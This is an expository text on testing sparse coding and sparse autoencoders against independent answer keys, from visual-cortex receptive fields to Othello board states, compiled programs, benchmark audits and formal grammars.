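Researchers tested sparse coding against outside evidence long before anyone applied it to language models. In the 1990s, they trained dictionaries on photographs and compared the results with physiologists' recordings of cells in the visual cortex. The first comparisons looked good, but a stricter one showed clear mismatches. A different sparsity rule then removed many of them.

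### What simple cells respond to

The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Physiologists study it by placing a fine electrode beside a single cell, showing the animal spots, bars or gratings, and recording when the cell fires. The cell's receptive field is the region of the image that affects its firing, together with the pattern of light and dark that makes the cell fire.

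Simple cells have separate "on" regions, where light makes the cell fire more, and "off" regions, where light makes it fire less. These regions are often long and lie side by side, so the cell responds best to an edge or bar at a particular angle. Ringach (2004) recounts an early proposal that each long region comes from adding up inputs whose own receptive fields lie in a row. Complex cells would then combine the outputs of simple cells that prefer the same angle at different positions.

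Three properties of simple cells became the target for image coding. Their receptive fields are localised (they cover a small part of the image), oriented (they respond most strongly to a particular angle) and bandpass (they respond to stripes within a limited range of widths).

### Learning filters from photographs

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described each image I as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ:

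I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The patterns form the dictionary, and aᵢ is the strength of pattern i in one image. Training reduces

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where the first sum runs over the pixels, σ is a scaling constant and S sets the cost of activity. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S, with similar results. With |x|, this is essentially the standard SAE loss, applied to pixels instead of activations. But the strengths could be negative, and the algorithm searched for the best strengths for each image, whereas an SAE's encoder calculates them in one step.

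For the same sum of squares, all three penalties are lower when activity is more concentrated. For example, with log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, the penalty is 2 × log 2 = 1.39 for the strengths (1, 1) and log 3 = 1.10 for (√2, 0).

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the patterns were localised, oriented and selective for different stripe widths. They then mapped the units much as a physiologist would, by recording each unit's response to a spot at every position. The resulting receptive fields looked very similar to the learned patterns.

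The match was informative because the training used no recordings from cells. It used only photographs and had two goals, to preserve the image and to keep the strengths sparse. The photographs alone did not guarantee the match. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular patterns that capture the most variance, produced patterns spread over the whole patch, and the vast majority resembled no known receptive field in the cortex.

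Olshausen and Field, however, already knew what receptive fields they were looking for. Several earlier studies had trained algorithms on images to produce such fields, and none had produced a complete set with all three properties. Researchers could therefore keep trying objectives until one gave the known answer. Although the algorithm wasn't trained on the recordings, they still influenced the choice of what to try.

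The numbers also agreed approximately. The learned patterns had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the highest frequency in each range is about 2.1 times the lowest for the patterns and 2.8 times for the cells. The average ratio of length to width was 1.3 for the patterns and about 2 for the cells. Olshausen and Field called these characteristics reasonably similar.

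In the same paper, the researchers also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known components, which were single pixels, gratings or small overlapping stripe patterns. It recovered the components in each case. Like the toy models used for SAEs, this test showed that the method could find sparse components when they existed. Natural photographs have no known list of components, so the researchers compared the results for those with the cortex.

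In a follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) considered what sparse coding would mean for V1 if the code had more patterns than the images have effective dimensions. The patterns then have to overlap, as feature directions do in superposition, which brings image coding closer to today's dictionaries.

### Comparing whole distributions

In *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998) made the comparison stricter by matching whole distributions instead of averages. They used independent component analysis (ICA), a close relative of sparse coding that looks for components whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible. A typical run trained on 120,000 patches from a set of 4,212 photographs.

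They compared the resulting filters with published measurements of simple cells in macaque monkeys. A statistical test found no significant difference in four properties:

- the range of stripe widths a cell responds to (p > 0.26)
- the range of angles (p > 0.18)
- the length of the receptive field (p > 0.68)
- the ratio of length to width (p > 0.47).

Simple cells and ICA filters differed in the stripe width that produced the strongest response (p < 0.001). This width varies widely among simple cells, but for nearly all the ICA filters it was close to the finest that the pixels could show. A preliminary analysis of video produced many filters for wider stripes, so using still photographs may have caused much of this mismatch.

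The four matches are weaker evidence than they may appear. Finding no significant difference between two distributions does not establish that they are the same, and the error bars were wide because they included the variation between sets of photographs. Waterside and woodland scenes produced noticeably different filters. For length, the researchers stretched the scale of the ICA results to fit the cells, so that comparison tested only the shape of the distribution.

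Van Hateren and van der Schaaf also clarified that the comparison should use the filter that calculates a unit's strength, which corresponds to its receptive field, rather than the pattern the unit adds to the image. The filter and the pattern differ when patterns overlap. Suppose an image has two pixels and the dictionary has the patterns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The filter that recovers the strength of the first pattern is (1, −0.75). Its negative part cancels the second pattern, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. An SAE's encoder and decoder differ in the same way. Coverage of a chess or Othello board tests the encoder's output, while comparing decoder directions with a compiled program's variables tests the decoder.

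### The mismatch in shape

*Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields* (Ringach, 2002) measured the full two-dimensional shape of receptive fields in anaesthetised macaques and tested whether sparse coding and ICA produced the same shapes. Even tiny eye movements could blur the measurements, so Ringach kept only the 70 of 107 cells whose results seemed stable.

Ringach described each receptive field with a Gabor function, which is a set of stripes that fades out with distance from the centre:

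h(x, y) = A · exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

Here x runs across the stripes and y along them, f is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, φ shifts the stripes sideways, and σₓ and σᵧ set how quickly the pattern fades in each direction. Two numbers then describe the shape, whatever its size, position or angle:

nₓ = σₓ f and nᵧ = σᵧ f

Most of the pattern lies within 2σₓ of the centre, a span of 4σₓ. With nₓ = 0.5, this span holds two full cycles, or about four stripes, though the outer ones are faint. With nₓ = 0.1, it holds less than half a cycle, so the receptive field can be a single blob.

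The recorded cells' receptive fields ranged from blobs to several long stripes. Most of the sparse-coding units, which came from Olshausen, and most of the ICA filters had too many stripes. Neither method produced many blobs, although these were common among the monkeys' cells. The sparse-coding units did resemble the more sharply tuned cells in that both tended to have a light region on one side of the centre and a dark region on the other.

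The averages published in 1996 already pointed in this direction. For a Gabor function, the bandwidth in octaves is approximately

log₂[(nₓ + 0.19)/(nₓ − 0.19)]

so 1.1 octaves corresponds to an nₓ of about 0.51, and 1.5 octaves to about 0.39. The learned patterns therefore had more stripes than the average cell. The formula also suggests why a comparison of bandwidths could miss the blobs. When nₓ is below about 0.19, the response never falls to half its maximum on the low-frequency side, so the cell has no bandwidth in octaves to include in a histogram.

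Ringach thought it too early to reject sparse coding as an explanation of simple cells. The predicted shapes depend on which photographs researchers choose, how they process them and which algorithm they use, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly. Simple cells might also do something other than represent the whole image. Low coverage in OthelloGPT is ambiguous in much the same way.

### Changing the sparsity rule

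Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, suspected that the original form of sparsity was responsible for the mismatch. The 1996 model charges each unit according to its strength, so many units can stay weakly active. Rehn and Sommer instead charged a fixed price θ for every active unit:

E = ½ Σ (x − x̂)² + θ × (number of active units)

A unit whose pattern has length 1 and whose strength is a can reduce the first term by at most a²/2. Using it is worthwhile only if a²/2 exceeds θ, so a must be greater than √(2θ). With θ set to 0.31, the minimum is about 0.79. The trained model's distribution of strengths had a gap of about this size, with units either off or clearly on.

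Both models had three times as many units as pixels. Rehn and Sommer compared them with Ringach's data on 146 recorded cells. The model with the fixed penalty produced blobs, edge detectors and fields with many stripes, in proportions much closer to those of the cells. The model with the original penalty produced mainly edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer attribute the difference to how few units the fixed-penalty model uses for each image. Each unit learns from a small, tightly selected set of images, which allows more varied shapes.

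This success was less independent than the 1996 result. Rehn and Sommer tried values of θ across several orders of magnitude and kept the one that produced receptive fields best matching the recorded cells. They tuned the original model the same way and it still failed to produce the full range of shapes, so tuning alone doesn't explain the new model's advantage. A fresh set of recordings would still have been a stronger test.

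The June 2024 Othello experiment is a loose parallel. It found more single-square latents with methods that limited the number of active latents than with the standard penalty. In both cases, comparison with an outside answer key showed a difference between sparsity rules. Rehn and Sommer's model also reconstructed images better than a version of the original model with its weak units removed, so in the image-coding case a label-free measure agreed with the physiological comparison.

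### How much of the cortex was in the test?

Simple cells are only part of V1, and recordings cover only some of its cells. Olshausen (2004), in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, estimated that researchers had adequately sampled about 40% of the population, and considered this estimate generous. Recordings miss perhaps 5–10% of cells because their electrical signals are small, another 5–10% because they do not seem to respond to visual stimuli, and 50–60% because they rarely fire. These groups overlap.

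The models explained only about 30–40% of the variation in the responses of the cells researchers did sample. Multiplying the two figures gives 12–16%, which leaves the roughly 85% in the title. The calculation is crude, but a receptive-field model also predicted responses to natural films poorly for almost all the cat cells in one set of recordings.

The bias against quiet cells matters particularly for a theory of sparse coding. Suppose the average firing rates of cells follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 spike per second, and researchers skip every cell below that rate. They would miss 63% of the cells, and the remaining ones would average 2 spikes per second. If V1 uses a very sparse code, electrodes are most likely to miss the cells that would show this best.

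Olshausen cites recordings by Vinje and Gallant that support sparse coding without relying on the shape of the receptive fields. The recordings compared V1 responses to natural scenes shown through a window the size of the receptive field with responses when the surroundings were visible too. The responses were sparser with the surroundings visible. When the image was four times as wide as the receptive field, each spike carried on average 1.85 times as much information about the image. These results do not show which dictionary the cells use.

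Matching shapes cannot establish that either, because other objectives produce similar shapes. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) shows that sparse coding, ICA and some models of how connections between neurons change can all be rewritten as nonlinear Hebbian rules, which strengthen connections between cells that are active together. On natural images, a broad class of these rules produced oriented receptive fields, so such fields are evidence for these rules in general more than for sparse coding in particular. Ringach's finer measurements are more useful for choosing between theories, since two methods that both produce oriented fields can still differ in how many stripes or blobs they produce.

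Newer models of V1 often aim to predict each cell's response instead of the overall distribution of shapes. *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex* describes small neural networks fitted separately to individual cells in mice and monkeys. These networks predicted responses as well as the best existing models. Their second layers needed an average of 32 filters for a mouse cell and 7 for a monkey cell, compared with 320 in the earlier shared model. But the networks learned from the cells' own responses, so their accuracy is weak evidence about whether sparse coding of images would have predicted those responses.

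### Cells, boards and programs compared

The table compares recorded cells with the two answer keys for artificial networks.

| | Recorded cells | Board state | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the key independent of the dictionary method? | Yes, although researchers later tuned models to fit it | Yes, although researchers choose which properties to list | Yes, the program comes first |
| Does it describe the system's own units? | Yes | No, it describes the game | Yes, the variables the network computes with |
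| Does it allow comparison unit by unit? | In principle, but most comparisons used distributions | Yes, for each property in each position | Yes, for each variable on each input |
| How complete is it? | About 40% of cells adequately sampled | Complete for piece locations, but not for everything the network represents | Complete |
| Did the system arise by learning? | It developed through evolution and experience | Yes, the network learned from games | No, people wrote the program |

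Board games allow a more precise test than V1 did. Researchers know what is on every square in every position, so they can count exactly how often a latent's activity matches the board. The V1 studies compared the distribution of learned filter shapes with the distribution of receptive-field shapes, but never matched a particular filter to a particular cell. Even a perfect match between the distributions would not show whether any unit in the model responds to the same images as any cell in the animal.

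But recorded cells have an advantage over even a longer list of board properties, because they are working parts of the visual system. Ringach's blob-shaped receptive fields belonged to such cells, whether or not anyone had expected them, so a theory that produced no blobs failed to account for real cells. A board property such as "my disc is on d3" is a fact about the game, and the network may build it from other units, so a dictionary with no latent for it may not be missing any unit the network uses.

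Compiled programs describe the network's own variables, but people chose those variables, so a dictionary that recovers them has recovered a human design. Nobody designed the receptive fields of simple cells, so a match there was evidence that sparse coding could predict how a system organises itself. Networks trained to follow a compiled circuit come somewhat closer to the physiological test because training sets their weights, but that training also forces them to use the circuit people chose.

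Independence is also a matter of degree, and it decreases when researchers use a key to choose between methods. Rehn and Sommer used the recorded cells to choose θ. Cao and colleagues included board scores in the average they used to choose SAE configurations, and Karvonen and colleagues reported the best board scores among many SAEs. These are reasonable ways to find out what a method can do, but they make the chosen dictionary's score a less reliable guide to how the same settings would perform on a network with no key. Researchers could get a fairer estimate by choosing the settings for Othello without using the board, or by choosing them on one game and testing them on the other.

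Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer, in which only eight neurons per layer fire at a time, does better on these five points than any of the three. Its neurons existed before the SAE, they are the network's own units, and researchers can compare each one separately. The list of neurons is complete for the layer's output, and the weights came from training. Even so, the SAE recovered the neurons' directions poorly. The test's main weakness is that the researchers forced the network to be sparse, so its units may be unlike those of an ordinary transformer. But that sparsity should have made the SAE's task easier, so the poor result is hard to dismiss.

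### Does a fully recorded network need an outside test?

Many of the physiologists' limitations don't apply to artificial networks. Researchers can record every activation on every input without noise, repeat an input as often as they like, and change any activation and observe the result. Because the whole system is available, looking for an equivalent of the recorded cells may seem unnecessary.

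Recording every activation solves the sampling problem, but researchers train the dictionary on those same activations. Because training aims for low reconstruction error, achieving it does not independently confirm that the latents are the right units. Researchers can use new activations to check whether the dictionary has memorised its training data, but recording more will not help them choose between two dictionaries that reconstruct all the activations equally well.

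The physiologists also had a natural unit to compare with, because a cell is a separate physical object. The residual stream has no equivalent because its coordinates are arbitrary, and many neurons in ordinary networks respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Single cells may not be the right units in V1 either. The 1996 comparison assumed they were, but the shape of their receptive fields doesn't prove it.

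Experiments on the network provide some of the missing independent evidence. A standard SAE is trained without using the network's later layers, so how changing a latent affects the output is new information. The later layers' weights are also new information, and they show which components a given direction can affect. But changing a direction that combines several features can also affect the output, so interventions are better at ruling out latents that have no effect than at showing that a latent is one of the network's basic units.

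Othello would allow a closer copy of the 1996 test. Olshausen and Field trained their model on images that an animal might see, not on the activity of its cells. Researchers could likewise train a sparse dictionary on Othello boards, with each disc labelled "mine" or "theirs", without using OthelloGPT's activations. The dictionary would probably learn common arrangements, such as lines of discs of one colour. Researchers could then compare these arrangements with the patterns that OthelloGPT's neurons detect, many of which have known rules. They could make this comparison neuron by neuron instead of comparing distributions.

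A match between the dictionary learned from boards and the network's neurons would be evidence that sparse structure in the game predicts what the network learns. A dictionary trained on the network's activations can't show this by itself. If the board dictionary matched an SAE's latents but not the neurons, the likelier explanation would be that the sparsity penalty favours the same common arrangements in both dictionaries. The comparison also assumes that neurons are meaningful units, which is more plausible for the well-explained neurons in OthelloGPT than for most neurons in a language model.

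## What do these tests leave open about natural language?

Karvonen and colleagues warned that the two scores they devised, coverage and board reconstruction, apply only to chess and Othello and might not generalise. Text differs from a board in at least five ways that could affect a dictionary: it has no finite list of properties, its concepts vary enormously in frequency, many concepts are nested, many are vague, and a language model performs many tasks. Researchers have measured some of these effects, mostly on artificial data.

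### How text differs from a board

The board-game answer keys list 128 or 768 piece locations, so a dictionary with 8,192 latents has room for all of them. A language model probably represents more concepts than any SAE has latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built this shortage into SynthSAEBench, where SAEs with 4,096 latents reconstruct activations made from 16,384 features. When a dictionary is too narrow, mixing several features in one latent can lower its reconstruction error. The best SAE design reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974. The artificial features were also correlated and nested, so the shortage of latents may explain only part of this gap.

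The lack of a list of features in natural language also limits measurement. Karvonen and colleagues later introduced SAEBench, a suite of eight tests for dictionaries trained on language models. Its labelled tests cover only concepts with reliable labels, so they assess only a fraction of each dictionary's latents. A dictionary could do well on those latents and badly on the rest.

Concept frequencies also vary far more in text than in board games. Facts about an Othello square come up constantly during training. The SAEs in SAEBench trained on 500 million tokens, so a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear about 50 times. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, uneven frequencies more than halved the share of true directions that TopK recovered. Feature frequencies in SynthSAEBench range from 40% down to 0.05%, but even the rarest features appear about 100,000 times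 in a training run.

Nested concepts create a problem called feature absorption. Suppose a network has one direction for "mammal" and another for "pig", and both are active when a text mentions a pig. If the dictionary's "pig" latent points along both directions, the "mammal" latent can stay off, which makes the code sparser. The "mammal" latent then fires for every mammal except pigs, and it misses more mammals as the dictionary adds latents for dogs, horses and whales. Two latents are enough here because every pig is a mammal, whereas combining two board facts in this way takes a third latent, because each fact can hold without the other.

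Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, using latents for the first letter of a word. Larger dictionaries had clearly more absorption in nearly every design. The lists of piece locations contain no nested properties, so measuring coverage of them cannot reveal absorption.

Vague concepts are harder to score. A knight is either on f3 or not, but people disagree about whether a passage is polite. Suppose two annotators each call half of a set of passages polite but disagree on 10% of them. A latent that matched one annotator perfectly would have an F1 score of only 0.9 against the other's labels.

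SynthSAEBench includes a related measurement, although each of its features is still either on or off. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of active features vary more, the latents' directions became more accurate. But their F1 scores fell in every design, because interference could hide a weak feature. If borderline cases activate a vague concept weakly, its latent could also have the right direction and still classify those cases badly.

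The last difference is that a language model performs many tasks, while OthelloGPT and most compiled networks perform one. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small, some on ordinary web text and others only on the name-completion task that InterpBench also includes. In this task, the model should finish a sentence about two people with the name that has occurred only once. Changing two to six latents in the specialised SAEs gave partial control over the model's answer, while the general SAEs often required changing 32 or more. A dictionary trained on general text may therefore divide the information for one task among many more latents.

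### Do the rankings of designs transfer?

SAEBench compares seven designs at three dictionary sizes and six sparsity levels, on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which re-evaluated the whole collection, counts 252 SAEs. One of the designs is the Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain it:

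loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + sparsity terms

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. If the smallest group has a "mammal" latent but no "pig" latent, it has to use "mammal" for pigs too, which makes absorption less likely.

| Comparison | Board games | SAEBench, mainly Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE and newer designs | Gating and p-annealing both improve on the standard SAE | The standard SAE is worst on loss recovered and on four other tests |
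| P-annealed and gated SAEs | Similar coverage; some gated SAEs have higher loss recovered | Gated SAEs have higher loss recovered; p-annealed SAEs have less absorption |
| TopK and standard SAEs | 34 good single-square latents against 29 in one Othello experiment, but less readable latents in another | TopK is well ahead on loss recovered at low L0 |
| Matryoshka and other SAEs | Little difference | Matryoshka is best on five of eight tests but behind TopK on loss recovered |
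| Larger and smaller dictionaries | Larger ones have better coverage and reconstruction | Larger ones have better loss recovered and interpretability but more absorption |

The standard SAE's weakness is the board-game result that carries over best to natural language. P-annealed and gated SAEs also perform fairly similarly in both settings, though gated SAEs recover more of the loss in each. But the board-game tests did not show the Matryoshka SAE's advantage or the drawbacks of a larger dictionary. Nesting could explain both differences, since it is common in language and absent from the lists of piece locations.

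Even the standard SAE was the best design at one task, representing a labelled concept with a single latent, when it had 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. *CE-Bench* (2025) rated 36 of the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries for interpretability and found TopK and p-annealed SAEs best. But it used SAEBench's scores as its ground truth, so its agreement with SAEBench is not independent support. It also left out the Matryoshka SAE.

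Rankings can change between language models too. The Matryoshka SAE's advantage at removing a classifier's gender bias appeared in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. If so, different rankings on OthelloGPT and Gemma-2-2B do not necessarily mean that the board scores are flawed.

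### How reliable are the language-model scores?

Comparing rankings assumes that both sets of scores measure quality. In a May 2026 audit, Chanin examined six SAEBench tests and found problems with most.

One check repeated each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the repeated scores, two SAEs tested once each have to differ by at least

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

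for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For single-latent classification of labelled concepts, the threshold was 0.035 with the original 5 datasets and 0.004 with a newer version called sae-probes, which uses 113 and also fits its classifiers more carefully. A longer list of concepts probably accounts for part of the improvement, although it is still a tiny sample of what a language model represents.

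Targeted probe perturbation was the least stable test. It switches off the latents most linked to one class, such as a profession, and compares the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the probes for other classes. With 50 latents switched off, the average score was 0.094 and the threshold for telling two SAEs apart was 0.083, so most differences between SAEs would be too small to distinguish from noise.

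Chanin also tracked the scores while SAEs trained. When the tests switched off 500 latents, the scores for probe perturbation and for removing gender bias fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Another comparison covered four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures separated the variants reliably, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

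The tests also produced different rankings of the same SAEs. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 for four SAEs that differed widely in design and sparsity, and 0.08 for the four similar ones. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Researchers comparing small changes to a design could therefore get a different winner from each test.

Chanin ran the most direct check, training 35 SAEs on the artificial features of SynthSAEBench with five designs and seven sparsity levels. Because the true feature directions were known, Chanin could compare how closely the SAEs' directions matched them with the SAEs' scores on artificial versions of the tests.

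| Test | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| Classifying one feature with the best single latent | 0.70 |
| Classifying one feature with the best 16 latents | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents switched off | −0.03 |
| Bias removal, 10 latents switched off | 0.65 |
| Bias removal, 500 latents switched off | −0.64 |

The classification test was the most reliable, but with 16 latents it no longer distinguished between good dictionaries. Almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate, although the average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The bias test looks usable with 10 latents, but its correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the artificial model. It also underrated a perfect dictionary. Chanin recommends abandoning bias removal and probe perturbation.

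RAVEL tests whether edits to latents can change one fact without changing related ones. It needs a real language model, and automated interpretability needs real text, so neither could be checked against known quality in this way. The audit's experiments on training also used only Gemma-2-2B.

The Matryoshka SAE came first on five tests, including the two that failed the audit. Its lead is probably still real, because it also had the best F1 scores and directions on SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could compare the latents with the true features. But two thirds of those features are nested, so the comparison favours a design that handles nesting well.

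### Are the Sparse Transformer's neurons true features?

*Sparse Transformer*, published in October 2026, extends these tests to a model trained on text by comparing learned features with the model's own neurons. Its network with eight active neurons per layer is a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues found that transcoders matched the neurons' directions better than SAEs did, with average cosine similarities of 0.709 and 0.465. Whether this counts as finding features depends on whether the neurons themselves represent features.

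The neurons are real parts of the computation, and many have a readable meaning. Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 at random and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Small groups of neurons could also account for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Switching off all but 11 neurons left the probability at about 96% of its original value, while switching off only those 11 reduced it to about a fifth. Across 16 prompts, keeping 95% of the original probability took a median of 12 neurons, and at most 49 for all but one prompt.

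The high automated interpretability score comes from a sample of 100 of the model's 40,960 neurons. A neuron can also be a true unit of the network without representing a single concept. One neuron in the last layer fires most strongly on "made sure" shortly after "From that day on", and only about a tenth as strongly on "made sure" in some other sentences. It looks like a combined latent, and the cause may be similar. With only eight neurons allowed to be active, the network can score better by using one for a common combination, just as an SAE can when its active latents are limited. A dictionary that separated the two phrases might be easier to understand but score worse.

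It is therefore safer to call the neurons "true units of the MLP layers" than "true features". Korznikov and colleagues call them an operational ground truth. The key also leaves out the residual stream and the attention heads, which have no such limit. The model is too small for features such as world knowledge or abstract reasoning, so these results give little evidence about how well dictionaries would recover them.

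The SAEs' poor match is still informative, and it was not limited to one design. Their average similarity ranged from 0.365 to 0.469 across five combinations of design and sparsity. These averages may even be too high, because one latent can be the closest match for several neurons.

The Matryoshka SAE had the lowest similarity, 0.365 compared with 0.464 for TopK, although it beats TopK on most of SAEBench. This is possibly because the Sparse Transformer's neurons have no built-in hierarchy, and there is no need to put general concepts first in a dictionary as wide as the layer. The best design may depend on whether the known features are nested and how many latents are available. Korznikov and colleagues released all 35 models they trained, with different widths and sparsity levels, but other researchers have had little time to use them.

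### Grammars as an answer key

A formal language, such as the set of all strings of correctly matched brackets, has exact rules like a game but consists of sequences of symbols like text. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a small fragment of English. More than 99% of the strings each network generated followed the rules. The researchers then trained SAEs on the output of the first layer and looked for latents that tracked the grammar.

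In the network trained on arithmetic strings, where each operator comes before the numbers it applies to, one latent fired exactly when the string needed one more expression to be complete. The English network had latents for each part of speech.

To test whether the network used these latents, Menon and colleagues fixed one at a chosen value and let the network continue writing. If the arithmetic latent controlled the count, fixing it at its maximum should have made the network stop after one more expression. But when a string needed four more expressions, the network still wrote four, whether the latent was fixed at its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum. Fixing the adjective latent in the English network also had essentially no effect.

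These experiments show that a latent can track a grammatical fact without controlling the behaviour that depends on it, but the network may still use the fact in other ways. After the first layer, the residual stream still carries information about the current word, so the second layer could identify an adjective without using the direction the SAE found. Other latents could also carry the arithmetic count. In OthelloGPT, successful edits to the board often required changes at several layers.

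The results also depended heavily on training choices. When the English network ran on reconstructions from TopK SAEs, with no rescaling of the activations, its output was still grammatical 92% of the time. This fell to 0.4% when the researchers rescaled both the inputs and the reconstructions. With the standard penalty and no rescaling, it was 0.3%. TopK latents were also easier to interpret, which agrees with *CE-Bench* but not with Zhang's early trials on 6×6 Othello.

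Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's loss to encourage latents that affect the output. For two tokens with latent strengths l₁ and l₂, it compares the output from a mixture of the latents with the same mixture of the outputs:

causal loss = ‖g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) − [λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)]‖²

Here g is the rest of the network, including the SAE's decoder, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this term, changing the adjective latent did shift the following words as the grammar predicts. But such latents appeared only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and none appeared for brackets or arithmetic. The term is zero when g is linear, so it favours latents with a simple, direct effect on the output. In this grammar, the same kinds of word can always follow an adjective, verb or adverb, but the kinds that can follow a noun depend on the noun's role in the sentence.

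Menon and colleagues cite Chaudhary and Geiger's study of GPT-2 Small to support several of their claims. SAEBench later included RAVEL, which also edits latents and measures the effect on a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, near-random dictionaries did about as well as normal ones at changing single facts, so such tests need a random baseline.

### Supervised dictionaries for one language task

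For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from labels to show what an SAE could ideally achieve. Three facts describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The dictionary has one vector for each possible value of each fact:

vector for a value = (average activation when the fact has that value) − (average over all sentences)

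The vector for "Mary" as the name that occurs once, for instance, is the average activation over all sentences in which Mary has that role, minus the overall average. The activation for any sentence is approximately the overall average plus that sentence's three vectors. To change one fact, researchers subtract the vector for its current value and add the vector for another.

An edit should have the same effect as inserting the activation from a sentence in which the fact is different. Edits with the supervised dictionary produced the same predicted word as that insertion in more than 80% of cases. The specialised SAEs could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that occurs once. The general SAEs did about as well as specialised SAEs whose directions were random and untrained. Both kinds of SAE still had many latents with readable meanings. An SAE can therefore be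 useful for describing a task but much less useful for controlling it.

One reason may be what Makelov and colleagues call feature occlusion. At one point in GPT-2 Small's circuit, the activation contains both names, and erasing either affects the answer by a similar amount. The SAEs found latents for many of the names that occur once but for few of the repeated names, whose vectors are slightly shorter. When the researchers shortened the vectors for the names that occur once, latents for the repeated names appeared. The loss helps to explain this, because omitting a vector of length 1 adds 1 to the squared error, while omitting a perpendicular one of length 0.9 adds only 0.81. An SAE can therefore miss a fact that affects the network's answer because another fact has a slightly longer vector.

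The method works only where researchers already know which facts a task depends on. Makelov and colleagues could rely on an earlier analysis of GPT-2's circuit. They also did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might narrow the gap.

SAEBench cites the supervised dictionaries as earlier work but does not use them as one of its tests. Other work has continued to compare SAEs with methods that use labels. Chanin recounts that Kantamneni and colleagues found SAE-based classifiers worse than ordinary linear probes even when labels were scarce or noisy, and that Wu and colleagues found SAEs less effective than prompting for steering a model's behaviour. The first result resembles the gap between dictionaries and probes in chess and Othello.

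### Does failure on an easy test predict failure on text?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on SynthSAEBench are informative about real language models. In the benchmark, every feature is a fixed direction and every activation is a sparse sum, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model. They also found that the benchmark reproduces patterns seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite mediocre reconstruction, and a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision.

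Researchers already knew these patterns, so they are weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be. SynthSAEBench suggests a new prediction about Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. As the artificial features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the features less well. Finding the same pattern in language models whose features overlap more would strengthen the argument.

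The argument works only if the test is easier than text in every respect that matters, and Othello is not. Every Othello position has 64 active facts in 512 dimensions, or one for every 8 dimensions. SynthSAEBench has about 34 active features in 768 dimensions, or one for every 23. Nobody knows the true number for a language model, but a typical SAE with 100 active latents on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions also has one for every 23. If dictionaries fail on Othello because active facts are so dense, they could do better on text.

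Chess has fewer pieces on the board, yet coverage there was similar, which is some evidence that density is not the whole explanation. The SAEs also did poorly on the Sparse Transformer, whose activity is sparse by design.

Whether a failure carries over to language models therefore depends on its cause. For example, correlated facts encourage latents that combine them in both settings, so we should expect this kind of failure in language models too. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between their artificial features, the SAEs explained more of the variance but had slightly lower F1 scores.

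Researchers could measure the effect of density in Othello by training separate SAEs on positions with few discs and positions with many, then comparing each SAE's coverage with that of a random-network baseline on the same positions. The baseline is necessary because a latent that is always on has a higher F1 score on a crowded board. If density is the main problem, the SAEs trained on emptier boards should beat their baseline by more. But discs have also changed colour less often early in the game, which may make the board easier to represent and so produce the same result. Linear probes trained on the same two sets of positions would show how much of the difference comes from the network itself.
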